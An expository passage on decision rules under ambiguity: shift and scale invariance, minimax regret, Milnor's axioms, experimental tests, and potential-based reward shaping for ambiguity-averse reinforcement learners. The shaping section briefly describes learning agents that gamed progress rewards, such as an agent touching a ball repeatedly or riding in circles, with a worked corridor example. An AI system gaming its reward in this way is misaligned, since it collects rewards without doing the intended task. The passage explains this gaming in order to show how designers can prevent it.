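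The condition does not guarantee that a shift is harmless under maxmin rules that aren't Choquet rules. In the urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, a bet of 10 on blue has a maxmin value of 0, so the agent prefers a sure 3. Now add a payment of 10 on "blue or yellow" to both options. The bet, the sure amount and the payment are all compatible with ranking blue first, yellow second and red last, but the agent now prefers the bet. It is worth 10, because it pays 20 on blue and 10 on yellow, while the sure option is worth 8. The payment hedges the bet because fewer blue balls mean more yellow ones. Under maxmin, whether a shift is harmless depends on how the acts and the shift rank the distributions in the agent's prior set, not on how they rank the states. If an act f and a shift k share a worst-case distribution, adding k to f increases its value by exactly V(k).

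### Rescaling utility in some states

Multiplying utilities by a positive factor m(s) that differs between states can change choices even under expected utility, as the farmer found when utilities tripled in the dry state. But a change of probabilities gives an exact description of the new choices:

Σ p(s) m(s) f(s) = E_p(m) × Σ p′(s) f(s), where p′(s) = p(s) m(s) / E_p(m)

The farmer's factors are 3 and 1, so E_p(m) is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. The probability of a dry summer rises from 0.3 to 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. Someone who sees only the farmer's choices can't tell whether the farmer cares three times as much about dry summers or expects them more often. The probabilities an economist infers from choices therefore depend on an assumption about how utilities compare between states.

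A maxmin agent has several distributions, each with its own factor E_p(m). If m has the same expected value under all of them, the factor comes outside the minimum, and the agent behaves like a maxmin agent whose prior set consists of the distributions p′. In Ellsberg's urn, doubling utilities on red makes E_p(m) equal to 4/3 under every distribution. The agent's new prior set gives red a probability of one half and blue anything from 0 to one half, as if 45 of the 90 balls were red.

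When the expected value of m varies across the priors, no maxmin rule can describe the rescaled choices, whatever set of priors it uses. Adding a constant b to every utility never changes maxmin choices, so if such a rule existed, adding b before the rescaling would have no effect. In the original units, however, this adds b × m(s), a shift that differs between states and is harmless in every choice only if m is crisp, meaning that its expected value doesn't vary.

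For instance, doubling utilities on blue makes E_p(m) vary from 1 to 5/3. After the doubling, a bet of 10 on yellow is worth 0 and a sure 5 becomes (5, 10, 5), worth 5, so the agent takes the sure option. If every utility had been 10 higher before the doubling, the bet would have become (10, 20, 20), worth 16.67, and the sure option (15, 30, 15), worth 15, so she would have taken the bet. Her choices after the doubling follow the confidence rule, and she has less confidence in a distribution the more probability the original one gave to blue.

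Rescaling utility separately in each state also causes a problem for capacities. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* notes that it can change which state has the higher utility, and the Choquet rule's weights depend on that order. The weights therefore have a clear meaning only if utilities are comparable between states.

### Minimax regret

An agent who wants to ignore every state-dependent shift doesn't have to maximise expected utility. Under *minimax regret*, the rule that Savage proposed in 1951, she compares each act with the best that was available in each state. The regret of f in state s is

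[highest g(s) among the available acts g] − f(s)

and she chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. A state-dependent shift adds k(s) to both terms and cancels. A common rescaling multiplies every regret by the same number, so it doesn't change her choice either.

But her choices then depend on the menu, meaning the set of acts on offer. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) gives a menu of four acts on which the rules disagree. The last column below leaves out act A.

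| Act | Utility in states 1 and 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Largest regret without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 9) | 1 | 3 | not available |
| B | (3, 6) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | (2, 7) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | (4, 4) | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If A isn't available, minimax regret picks B. Adding A makes the agent switch to C, even though she doesn't choose A. A raises the best utility in state 2 from 7 to 9, which increases B's largest regret from 1 to 3. An added act can have this effect only if it is the single best act in some state, so adding an act that is worse than another in every state never changes the choice.

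Minimax regret is equivalent to applying the older rule, which looks only at the lowest utility, after a particular state-dependent shift. In the table, the older rule picks D and minimax regret picks C. Adding 5 to every act's utility in state 1 makes the best utility 9 in both states. The four profiles become (6, 9), (8, 6), (7, 7) and (9, 4), and both rules pick C. They agree because when the best utility is the same in every state, regret equals that number minus utility. The menu determines the shift, so adding an option can change which act minimax regret picks.

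Any rule that measures utility from a benchmark in each state is also unaffected by these shifts, provided the benchmark shifts by the same amount. Gulko and Leung propose measuring from the worst available act in each state instead of the best, and choosing the act with the largest guaranteed margin, which they call its safety. Under this rule, adding an option that nobody would want can change the choice between the others. For example, a travel camera has utilities (4, 4) on safari and at a football match, and a sports camera has (2, 6). Each is the worst camera in one state, so both have a safety of 0. If the shop also displays an obsolete camera with utilities (3, 3), the travel camera is never the worst, so its safety rises to 1 and it becomes the better choice. People sometimes react this way. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36 per cent of people chose a good pen over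 $6, but 46 per cent chose it when an unattractive pen was also on offer.

Gulko and Leung mention minimax regret among the rules that can resolve Ellsberg's paradox, but whether it does depends on the menu. If the agent sees each pair of bets separately, the second pair is the first with the same payment on yellow added to both bets. This leaves every regret unchanged, so she must rank the two pairs alike. A version of the rule for agents with a set of priors replaces the largest regret with the highest expected regret over the set. The highest expected regret is 6.67 for red and 3.33 for blue, so she bets on blue and then on "blue or yellow". She ranks the bets as a maxmin agent does only when all four are on one menu, because the best utility is then 10 whatever colour is drawn.

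### Milnor's axioms

In *Games Against Nature* (1954), Milnor compared rules for an agent who has no information about which state is likelier. He writes acts as rows and states as columns, and his axioms include the invariances discussed here. *Linearity* covers common shifts and rescalings, and *column linearity* covers state-dependent shifts. *Row adjunction* means that a new option never changes the ranking of the old ones. *Column duplication* means that splitting a state into two with identical outcomes doesn't change the ranking.

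| Rule | Linearity | Column linearity | Row adjunction | Column duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities (Laplace) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowest utility (Wald) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted average of lowest and highest utility (Hurwicz) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No sensible rule for such an agent can have "yes" in all four columns. She has no reason to treat one state differently from another, so she must be indifferent between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Suppose state-dependent shifts also don't affect her choices. Adding 2 to both acts in the first state and 5 in the second gives (6, 5) and (2, 9), so she must be indifferent between these too. In general, moving utility from one state to another makes an act neither better nor worse. If added options don't matter either, we can chain several such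 moves, so only an act's total utility across states matters.

The farmer's crops show why this conflicts with column duplication. Crop B, with (6, 6), has a higher total than crop A, with (2, 9). But if the farmer divides wet summers into windy and calm ones, the profiles become (6, 6, 6) and (2, 9, 9). Moving utility between states then turns crop A into (6.67, 6.67, 6.67), which is better than crop B, although neither the crops nor the weather has changed. An agent who has probabilities avoids the problem because she divides the wet state's probability between the two new states, and so no longer treats all states alike.

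Opinions differ about which axiom to drop. TU Delft's slides defend column linearity by arguing that one should make the best of one's own choices whatever nature does. Puppe and Schlag think the axiom has little intuitive appeal. They prefer to derive minimax regret from the full independence axiom, as the statistician Herman Chernoff did in 1954, applied to mixtures of every act on the menu with the same further act. In their version, the lowest-utility rule satisfies only certainty independence, but added options never affect it. Minimax regret satisfies full independence, but an added option can affect it unless that option is never uniquely best. A regret-minimiser can therefore accept the axiom behind Raiffa's argument against Ellsberg's choices, but she must also accept that the menu can influence what she chooses.

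The axiom that treats all states alike also has no effect if utilities in one state are always higher than in another. Puppe and Schlag give the example of acts (0, 20) and (1, 10), where the only possible utilities are 0 and 1 in the first state and 10, 20 and 25 in the second. The lowest-utility rule considers only the first state and picks (1, 10). A rule that considers only the second state satisfies the same axioms but picks (0, 20). A large enough state-dependent shift can separate the utilities of any two states in this way, and the axioms then don't require a rule to focus on the worse state.

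Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brings several versions of minimax regret into one framework and uses their sensitivity to the menu to define ambiguity. For an agent with a single distribution p, the expected regret of an act f is a number that depends only on the menu, minus the expected utility of f. She therefore maximises expected utility, and adding options to the menu never changes how she ranks the existing ones. If adding options does change her ranking, she must be using more than one distribution. Ghirardato and colleagues detect ambiguity by checking whether a preference between two acts reverses when both are mixed with a third. If the menu is mixed along with the acts, a regret-minimiser satisfies full independence however many distributions she considers, so this test would not detect her ambiguity.

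## Do people's choices respect these invariances?

To test whether a common shift changes someone's choices, an experimenter has to add the same amount of utility to every outcome. Adding the same amount of money usually doesn't do this, because an extra €10 may add more utility for someone who has won nothing than for someone who has just won €30. *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion* (Baillon and Placido, 2019) avoids this problem by keeping the prize fixed and varying the chances of winning it.

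### Adding chances instead of money

Their urn held 20 balls: 5 red, 5 black, and 10 that were yellow or green in an unknown proportion, with at least one of each. A bet paid €30 or nothing. If winning has utility 1 and not winning has utility 0, a lottery with a known chance p of winning has expected utility p, however much the subject values €30. Each subject chose repeatedly between a bet on the urn and lotteries with different known chances. Her switching point gives her *matching probability*, the known chance of winning that she finds as good as the bet. This is also the bet's value in units of utility.

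If n of the 20 balls are yellow, a bet on yellow wins with probability n/20. Letting red also win adds 5/20 whatever n is, which is a common shift of 0.25. Removing the red and black balls changes n/20 to n/10, which is a common rescaling by 2. A maxmin agent who thinks that between 3 and 7 balls are yellow has a matching probability of 0.15 for yellow, 0.40 for "yellow or red", and 0.30 for yellow in the smaller urn.

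Baillon and Placido recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam and excluded eight who had repeatedly chosen a plainly worse option. The other 70 were mildly ambiguity-averse on average. Their matching probabilities for a bet and its opposite added up to between 0.94 and 0.97, whereas an expected-utility maximiser's would add up to 1. When more colours won, matching probabilities rose by 0.02 to 0.04 more than a shift-invariant rule predicts. When extra losing balls diluted the urn, matching probabilities were 0.01 to 0.03 lower than a scale-invariant rule predicts. On average, people minded ambiguity less after an upward shift and at a larger scale.

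Within a 5 per cent margin of error, 29 of the 70 subjects responded to shifts as a shift-invariant rule requires, 31 became less ambiguity-averse as utility rose, and 10 became more so. For rescaling, the corresponding numbers were 26, 34 and 10. Only 18 subjects passed both tests, and many of these passed automatically because they were close to neutral about ambiguity. The next table covers the 29 subjects who were clearly ambiguity-averse.

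| | Aversion rises with scale | Aversion unaffected by scale | Aversion falls with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion rises after an upward shift | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Aversion unaffected by shifts | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Aversion falls after an upward shift | 0 | 4 | 11 |

The four people in the middle cell behaved as the maxmin rule predicts. The variational rule can also account for the three to their left, and the confidence rule for the four below them. These three rules, the best known, therefore fail to fit 18 of the 29 people they are meant to describe, including the largest group, the 11 whose aversion fell in both tests. The groups are small, though, and a different margin of error would move some people between cells.

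*Ellsberg Re-revisited*, an experiment with students and policy makers, also found that ambiguity aversion falls after an upward shift, but found no effect of scale. This pattern fits the confidence rule and the smooth model with a power function. The two experiments had the same result for shifts but differed on scale, so the evidence against shift-invariance is stronger than the evidence against scale-invariance.

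### Likely wins, unlikely wins and larger prizes

König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023), in *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, tested the two axioms behind the maxmin and variational rules and found behaviour that conflicts with both. They conclude that a good model must let people's attitude to ambiguity depend on the chances of winning. Baillon and Placido mention that the axioms also failed in an earlier experiment by Trautmann and Wakker, because attitudes to ambiguity differed between gains and losses.

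*Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) found that people betting on stock indices avoided ambiguity when gains were likely or losses unlikely, and sought it when gains were unlikely or losses likely. The difference between gains and losses is a problem for shift-invariance, because a large enough common shift turns every loss into a gain.

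People can seek ambiguity for unlikely gains and avoid it for likely ones without violating either invariance. Suppose an agent follows Choquet expected utility and gives an uncertain event with an estimated probability of π the weight 0.1 + 0.7π. She gives an event with an estimated probability of 0.1 a weight of 0.17, so she seeks ambiguity, and one with 0.9 a weight of 0.73, so she avoids it. Her choices still stay the same under every common shift and rescaling of utility, because her weights don't depend on the level of utility. To test shift-invariance, an experimenter has to raise the chance of winning by a known amount, as Baillon and Placido did, rather than add more uncertain events to the bet.

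Larger prizes raise a similar difficulty. Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017), in *Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses*, ran an experiment at Addis Ababa University in which 83 people could win up to 120 birr and another 62 could win up to 240. Even the smaller prize was worth a fifth to a quarter of a typical participant's monthly spending. Participants chose between sure amounts and bets on one or more of the numbers from 1 to 8. A transparent urn held one ball for each number, while in an opaque urn some numbers could be missing and others repeated.

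If a bet pays either a prize or nothing, and nothing has a utility of zero, raising the prize multiplies the bet's utilities by a common factor, even though doubling a prize seldom doubles its utility. So under a scale-invariant rule, if a bet with unknown odds on a small prize is as good as a known 0.6 chance of that prize, the same bet on a large prize is as good as a known 0.6 chance of the large prize. The curvature of utility may change the sure amount that the bet and the known chance are each worth, but it changes both in the same way.

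The results don't fit this prediction. The larger prize made people more cautious about the transparent urn by about the same amount at every probability. For the opaque urn, it made them much more cautious about likely gains but had no clear effect for unlikely ones. People therefore became more ambiguity-averse for likely gains (p = 0.002) and slightly more ambiguity-seeking for unlikely gains (p = 0.083), and the two effects cancelled on average. The pattern reversed for losses, with more ambiguity aversion when losses were unlikely and more ambiguity-seeking when they were likely.

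Scale therefore seems to matter, but its effect doesn't always go in the same direction. The variational rule predicts more caution at higher stakes, which fits the results for likely gains but not for unlikely ones. The data were also noisy. Bouchouicha and colleagues excluded 32 people whose answers implied that a better chance of winning made a bet worse, although they report that the main results are the same with those people included.

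### Why a shift of wealth is not a shift of utility

Economists often want to know whether people mind ambiguity less as they get richer. The experiments on shifts of utility don't answer this directly, because extra wealth raises the utility of every outcome by the same amount only if utility is linear in money.

Suppose an agent's utility from x euros is −100 × 2^(−x/10), so each extra €10 halves the gap between her utility and its upper limit of zero. She can have €5 for certain or a bet that pays €20 if a ball drawn from an urn is red and nothing otherwise. The bet gives her a utility of −25 if the ball is red and −100 if it isn't, while the sure €5 gives her −70.7. She follows a variational rule with an ambiguity index of 0 if half the balls are red and 5 if 30 per cent are, with the index linear in between and infinite elsewhere. Expected utility plus the index is −62.5 + 0 at one end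 of this range and −77.5 + 5 at the other. The bet is worth the lower total, −72.5, so she takes the €5.

If she receives another €10 whatever happens, every utility halves. The bet becomes (−12.5, −50), with totals of −31.25 + 0 and −38.75 + 5. It is worth the lower total, −33.75, and the sure option is now worth −35.4, so she switches to the bet. The extra money rescaled all her utilities by the same factor, and a variational agent is less cautious when differences in utility are smaller. Her rule is still shift-invariant and its costs haven't changed, though an observer would conclude that wealth had made her less averse to ambiguity. Under the maxmin rule, with the probability of red between 30 and 50 per cent, she would have taken the sure option both times.

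Her utility function has *constant absolute risk aversion*, so extra wealth never changes her choices between lotteries with known odds. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019) prove in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects* that her behaviour is typical. With this kind of utility, every risk-averse variational agent who doesn't follow the maxmin rule becomes less averse to ambiguity as she gets richer, and every risk-loving one becomes more averse. Wealth doesn't change how averse maxmin agents are to ambiguity.

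They also prove that ambiguity aversion can rise, fall or stay constant with wealth, in their sense, only for agents with constant absolute risk aversion. By their definition, one preference is less ambiguity-averse than another if it favours an act over a lottery whenever the other does. The act can be a lottery with known odds. So if an agent is less ambiguity-averse when rich than when poor, she must choose between lotteries when rich as she does when poor. If she maximises expected utility, she therefore ranks lotteries the same way at both levels of wealth.

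This is a demanding condition, since economists usually assume that people take more risks as they get richer. An earlier draft, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2017), *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Aversion*, shows that for a large class of preferences, a fall in risk aversion as wealth rises and a fall in ambiguity aversion as utility rises reinforce each other, making the agent more willing to accept uncertainty of either kind. Seeing only that rich people hold more uncertain assets is therefore not enough to tell how much each effect contributes.

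In the Rotterdam experiment, 50 of the 70 subjects had roughly constant absolute risk aversion. Baillon and Placido classify 18 of them as less ambiguity-averse when richer, 18 as unaffected and 14 as more ambiguity-averse. Of the 22 who were risk-neutral, for whom money and utility coincide, 11 became less ambiguity-averse and 3 became more so. Of the 22 who were risk-averse, 3 became less ambiguity-averse and 10 became more so.

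The figures for risk-averse subjects are less certain because they come from the tests of rescaling. Those tests shrink utilities towards the worst outcome, whereas extra wealth moves a risk-averse person's utilities towards their upper limit, as in the example with the extra €10. Measured from the worst outcome, this is a shrinkage combined with an upward shift. If someone's ambiguity aversion falls when utilities are scaled up or shifted up, the shrinkage raises it and the shift lowers it, and we can't tell from the tests of rescaling alone which effect is stronger.

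### Rules for people who mind ambiguity less when better off

Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, changes the weak axiom so that it applies in one direction only. If an uncertain act is at least as good as a sure amount, it must remain so when both improve by the same amount of utility, but not necessarily when both get worse. Any act f is exactly as good as a sure V(f), so after both gain k the act must be worth at least V(f) + k:

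V(f + k) ≥ V(f) + k for every k ≥ 0

A sure gain therefore raises an act's value by at least the amount of the gain, as it did for the smooth-rule agent with a square-root φ.

In one of Xue's formulas, the agent has a set of best-guess distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over all distributions within a certain distance of that set. The distance shrinks as her guaranteed utility rises. Suppose an urn holds 33 red balls and 67 that are black or yellow, and she can bet $100 on red or on black. With no other income, she may allow for as few as 20 black balls and choose red. If she also receives $10,000 whatever happens, she may rely almost entirely on her best guess of 33.5 black balls and choose black. Xue assumes for simplicity that utility is proportional to money here, so the reversal comes entirely from the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

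Xue assumes that agents never dislike mixing equally good acts. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* drops this assumption and proves that the inequality still describes exactly the agents who obey the one-way axiom. Its formula is again a game between Optimism and Pessimism, in which Optimism picks an ambiguity cost function from a collection that grows as the act improves, and Pessimism then picks the distribution. The formula is very general, but many different collections can represent the same choices, so an analyst can't recover the agent's own collection from her choices.

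*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (September 2026) proposes a rule whose parameters choices do reveal. It works like Choquet expected utility, except that the weight of each event depends on the overall value of the act. To find that value, one looks for a number v that the formula returns when it uses the weights for level v. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and red has the weight 0.3 + 0.2v. For the bet (0.5, 0) on red, the equation is

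v = 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2v)

and the solution is 0.167. The agent therefore prefers a sure 0.2. If both options gain 0.5, the bet becomes (1, 0.5), and the equation v = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2v) gives 0.722. The sure option is worth 0.7, so she switches to the bet. Only fixed weights would rule out every such reversal.

This agent also minds ambiguity less at a larger scale. She values the bet (1, 0) at 0.375, which is more than twice her value for (0.5, 0), so she fits the largest group in the Rotterdam table. To measure her weights, an experimenter can start from a sure amount v and find a bet she considers equally good, in which she gains a if red comes up and loses b if it doesn't. The weight of red at level v is then b/(a + b). At a sure 0.5, she would just accept a gain of 0.3 against a loss of 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.4. Repeating this at several levels would test the rule far more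 directly than existing experiments do. The results would not show whether she perceives less ambiguity at higher levels or merely minds it less.

A new rule may not be necessary. Baillon and Placido point out that the smooth model can fit their results if its function φ is neither exponential nor a power. One that works is φ(x) = √x + x. Suppose an urn of 100 balls is equally likely to hold 80 red balls or 5, and a bet yields 20 if a red ball is drawn. The bet is worth 8.15 under this φ, so the agent takes it over a sure 7.5. If all payoffs are divided by 100, the bet is worth only 0.070, so she takes the sure 0.075.

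Which model is right also matters for markets. Ambiguity-averse people who share some beliefs normally have no reason to bet against each other. But according to *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, they may bet even with identical beliefs if their aversion falls with scale, because they can then prefer uncertainty to full insurance.

### Errors or reasonable attitudes?

The violations could be mistakes. The average deviations in Rotterdam were small, and Baillon and Placido acknowledge that distorted perceptions of known probabilities could produce deviations of that size. In their simulations, even strong distortion biased the tests of shifts by no more than 5 per cent, so they used that margin to classify individuals. They also left out the tests of rescaling that were most sensitive to distortion.

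Random error doesn't explain the pattern well. It should push people in both directions, but after an upward shift, 31 subjects became less averse and 10 became more averse. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 experiments. A tendency to switch near the middle of a list of choices doesn't explain the pattern either, because it would make matching probabilities rise too little when more colours win, and they rose too much.

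The payment method could also have caused errors. Experimenters often pay for one decision chosen at random, and *Randomize at your own Risk* explains how this can hide ambiguity aversion. If a coin toss selects which of two decisions counts, a subject who bets on an event in one and against it in the other is hedged, as with Raiffa's coin flips, and may answer as if she were ambiguity neutral. Baillon and Placido tried to prevent this by putting the selected decision in a sealed envelope before the session began. Neutral subjects pass both tests, so hedging is more likely to have hidden violations than created them.

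Alternatively, the violations can be seen as reasonable. Xue imagines two people who may win or lose $500 with unknown probabilities, one with $550 to her name and the other with $50,000. It seems sensible for the poorer one to pay more for insurance. But this intuition is about wealth, and the fact that money matters more to her when she has little of it is enough to explain it. A defender of decreasing ambiguity aversion has to explain why she should be more cautious even when her utilities already reflect this.

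Another argument is that an agent whose weights depend on utility can't stick to her plans. Suppose she faces a fair coin. On heads she receives a prize worth 1. On tails she gets either the bet (1, 0) on red or a sure 0.4, whichever she chose in advance. Before the toss, choosing the bet is worth 0.722 and choosing the sure 0.4 is worth 0.7, as calculated earlier, so she plans to take the bet. If the coin lands tails, the bet is worth only 0.375, so she wants to switch to the sure 0.4, even though she has learned nothing about the urn. If the prize on heads had been worth 0, she would have planned to take the sure 0.4 from the start.

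A maxmin agent can also change her mind in this way if the prize on heads depends on the urn, but she can explain that such a prize may hedge her bet, which a sure prize cannot do. The defender can reply that before the toss the agent was evaluating her prospects as a whole, and that a good chance of a prize makes an uncertain bet easier to tolerate. Variational agents also need a reply like this, because the toss changes the scale of the stakes.

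It would help to know what people think of their own violations. An experimenter could show subjects the coin-toss problem and ask whether they would revise either choice, as Ellsberg asked his colleagues about his own problems.

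## Does reward shaping still work when the environment is ambiguous?

Designers of machines that learn by trial and error often add extra rewards to speed up learning. The finished machine should behave as if these rewards had never existed, so designers need to know which additions leave its choices unchanged. The standard answer assumes that the machine maximises expected reward. It mostly carries over to ambiguity-averse machines, but it can fail if the machine doesn't know where it is starting, or if the designer has built a guess about the probabilities into the rewards.

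### Rewards and potentials

The usual model of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). Here a state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position, rather than a complete way the world might be. The agent's *return* is its total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is at most 1, so later rewards usually count for less. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. Policies correspond to acts, and expected return to utility.

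A robot that earns points only for delivering a parcel may wander for a long time before it earns any. Rewards for progress can help, but they can also teach an agent to collect them instead of doing the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle collected its progress rewards by riding in circles.

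The same thing can happen in a small example. A robot carrying a parcel starts in a depot, can move back and forth between the depot and a corridor, and earns 10 points when it goes from the corridor to the customer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going straight to the customer has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the designer adds 3 points for each entry into the corridor, that return rises to 12. But going back and forth forever has a return of 3 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.81² + … ≈ 15.8, so a robot that maximizes its return never delivers the parcel.

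Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough guess at how good the state is. The addition to each reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under this *potential-based shaping*, the agent gains the potential of each state it enters and gives it back when it leaves. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, everything in between cancels:

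Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a process that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

Suppose the depot has a potential of 2 and the corridor a potential of 5. Entering the corridor now earns 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and delivering the parcel earns 10 − 5 = 5. Going straight to the customer therefore returns 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, which is 2 less than before. If the robot first goes back to the depot once, its return also falls by 2, from 7.29 to 5.29, so going round in circles no longer increases the return.

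Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Designers who do know more have other options, such as the method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the agent's own value estimates to correct each bonus so that the best actions stay best. But those estimates are for one particular environment. Potentials cancel along each path separately, without using any probabilities, so they are much better suited to an agent that doesn't trust a single set of probabilities.

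### Ambiguous transitions

Suppose the agent considers a whole set of transition models. Write J_P(π) for the expected return of policy π under model P. If the agent knows its starting state s₀ and every final state has potential zero, then for each policy and each model

shaped expected return = J_P(π) − Φ(s₀)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the return of every policy in every possible environment. It therefore doesn't change how policies rank under any shift-invariant rule, including maxmin, the variational rule and the smooth rule with an exponential φ. This holds even if the potential is a bad guess at the value of each state.

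The result also covers agents that care about the spread of their returns. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists risk measures that can replace the expected return, such as the average over a given share of the worst outcomes. Adding a constant to every return changes each of these measures by the same amount for all policies. Shaping lowers the return by Φ(s₀) on every path, so it doesn't change how these measures rank policies.

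Agents rarely compare whole policies one by one. They usually work backwards from the end, using an equation that relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For a maxmin agent, this worst-case Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where P(s, a) is the set of distributions the agent considers for the next state. To see what shaping does, add F to the rewards and try V(s′) − Φ(s′) as the new value of each next state. The right-hand side becomes

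max over a of min over p of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′)] = V(s) − Φ(s)

so V − Φ solves the shaped equation. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the worst-case equation has only one solution, so V − Φ must be the shaped value. The same action is best as before in every state, since every action available in s loses the same Φ(s).

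For example, a robot in a depot can take a short cut or the main road. The short cut is clear with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise flooded. Ignoring discounting, the robot earns 10 on a clear short cut, 0 on a flooded one, and 3 on the main road. In the worst case the short cut is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the robot takes the main road. If shaping gives the clear short cut a potential of 10 and the depot a potential of 4, a robot on the clear short cut has 10 − 10 = 0 still to come. From the depot, the short cut is now worth 10 × 0.2 − 4 = −2 in the worst case and the main road is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot still prefers the main road by 1.

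Unlike the path-by-path argument, the Bellman equation requires the set of models to be *rectangular*, which roughly means that an opponent could pick the worst distribution in each state without restricting the choice in any other. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that, for rectangular sets, applying the equation repeatedly brings any two guesses at the values closer together, so there is only one solution. Without such an assumption, finding the best policy is NP-hard, as *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) points out. Shaping is still a common shift in those problems, even though solving them may be impractical.

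### A hidden starting state

The leftover term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but it isn't a constant if the agent doesn't know s₀. Suppose an agent starts in state A with probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise in state B, and must choose a plan without seeing which. Plan 1 returns 10 from A and 0 from B, while plan 2 returns 3 from both. A maxmin agent values plan 1 at 2, so it chooses plan 2.

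Now give A a potential of 10 and B a potential of 0. The agent loses 10 whenever it starts in A:

| | Return from A | Return from B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, original | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan 2, original | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan 1, shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 2, shaped | −7 | 3 | 0.8 × (−7) + 0.2 × 3 = −5 |

Plan 1 now has the higher worst-case expected return, 0 against −5. An expected-return maximiser who thought A and B equally likely would prefer plan 1 by 2 with or without shaping. For the maxmin agent, shaping has added a state-dependent shift that isn't crisp, because its expected value ranges from −8 to −2. The shift hedges plan 1 by reducing its return in the state where it does well. Any potential above 1.67 at A reverses the choice, so a potential of 10 is far more than needed.

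This is awkward because designers naturally give high potentials to states from which the agent can earn a lot. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that a potential intuitively gives the best guidance when it equals the best return achievable from each state. In the example, that potential is 10 at A and 3 at B. The shaped returns are then (0, −3) for plan 1 and (−7, 0) for plan 2, which are the negatives of the two plans' regrets. The lowest expected returns are −2.4 and −5.6, so the agent picks plan 1. This potential has turned a maxmin agent into one that minimises its highest expected regret.

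One easy way to prevent this is to give every possible starting state the same potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls such a potential *k-initial*, where k is the shared value. It proves that k-initial shaping and positive rescaling of the rewards correspond exactly to common shifts and common rescalings of return, leaving aside rewards for transitions that never occur. So k-initial shaping leaves choices unchanged under every shift-invariant rule, whatever the agent believes about its starting state. Combining it with a positive rescaling also leaves maxmin choices unchanged, but can change choices under some variational rules.

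The other way is to attach potentials to what the agent has observed instead of to the hidden state. Before the agent has observed anything, its potential is a single number, so both plans lose the same amount wherever the agent starts. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a potential of this kind for agents whose noisy sensors leave them unsure how far they have got with a task. It averages the potentials of the possible stages, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. If the agent in the example starts with a belief of one half in A, its starting potential is 5. Plans 1 and 2 are then worth −3 and −2 in the worst case, so plan 2 is still better. Even a quite wrong belief would not change which plan is better, because the agent gains and gives back the same calculated number at each step.

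If the agent can see whether it is in A or B before choosing, the problem disappears. It compares 10 with 3 in A and 0 with 3 in B, and shaping subtracts the same amount from both values in each comparison.

### Shaping averaged under one model

Some algorithms accept only rewards that depend on the current state and action. For example, the worst-case equation in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a reward r(s, a) outside the minimum, where it can't depend on the next state. A designer who wanted to add shaping to such an algorithm might replace the potential of the next state by its average under a best-guess model p₀:

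r(s, a) + γ Σ p₀(s′)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If p₀ is correct, this makes no difference on average. But if the next state really follows another distribution p, each step leaves behind an amount

γ Σ [p₀(s′) − p(s′)] Φ(s′)

because the agent gains the average potential when it acts and gives back the actual potential of the state it reaches. This amount depends on the action, so it isn't even a state-dependent shift, which would have to be the same for every policy.

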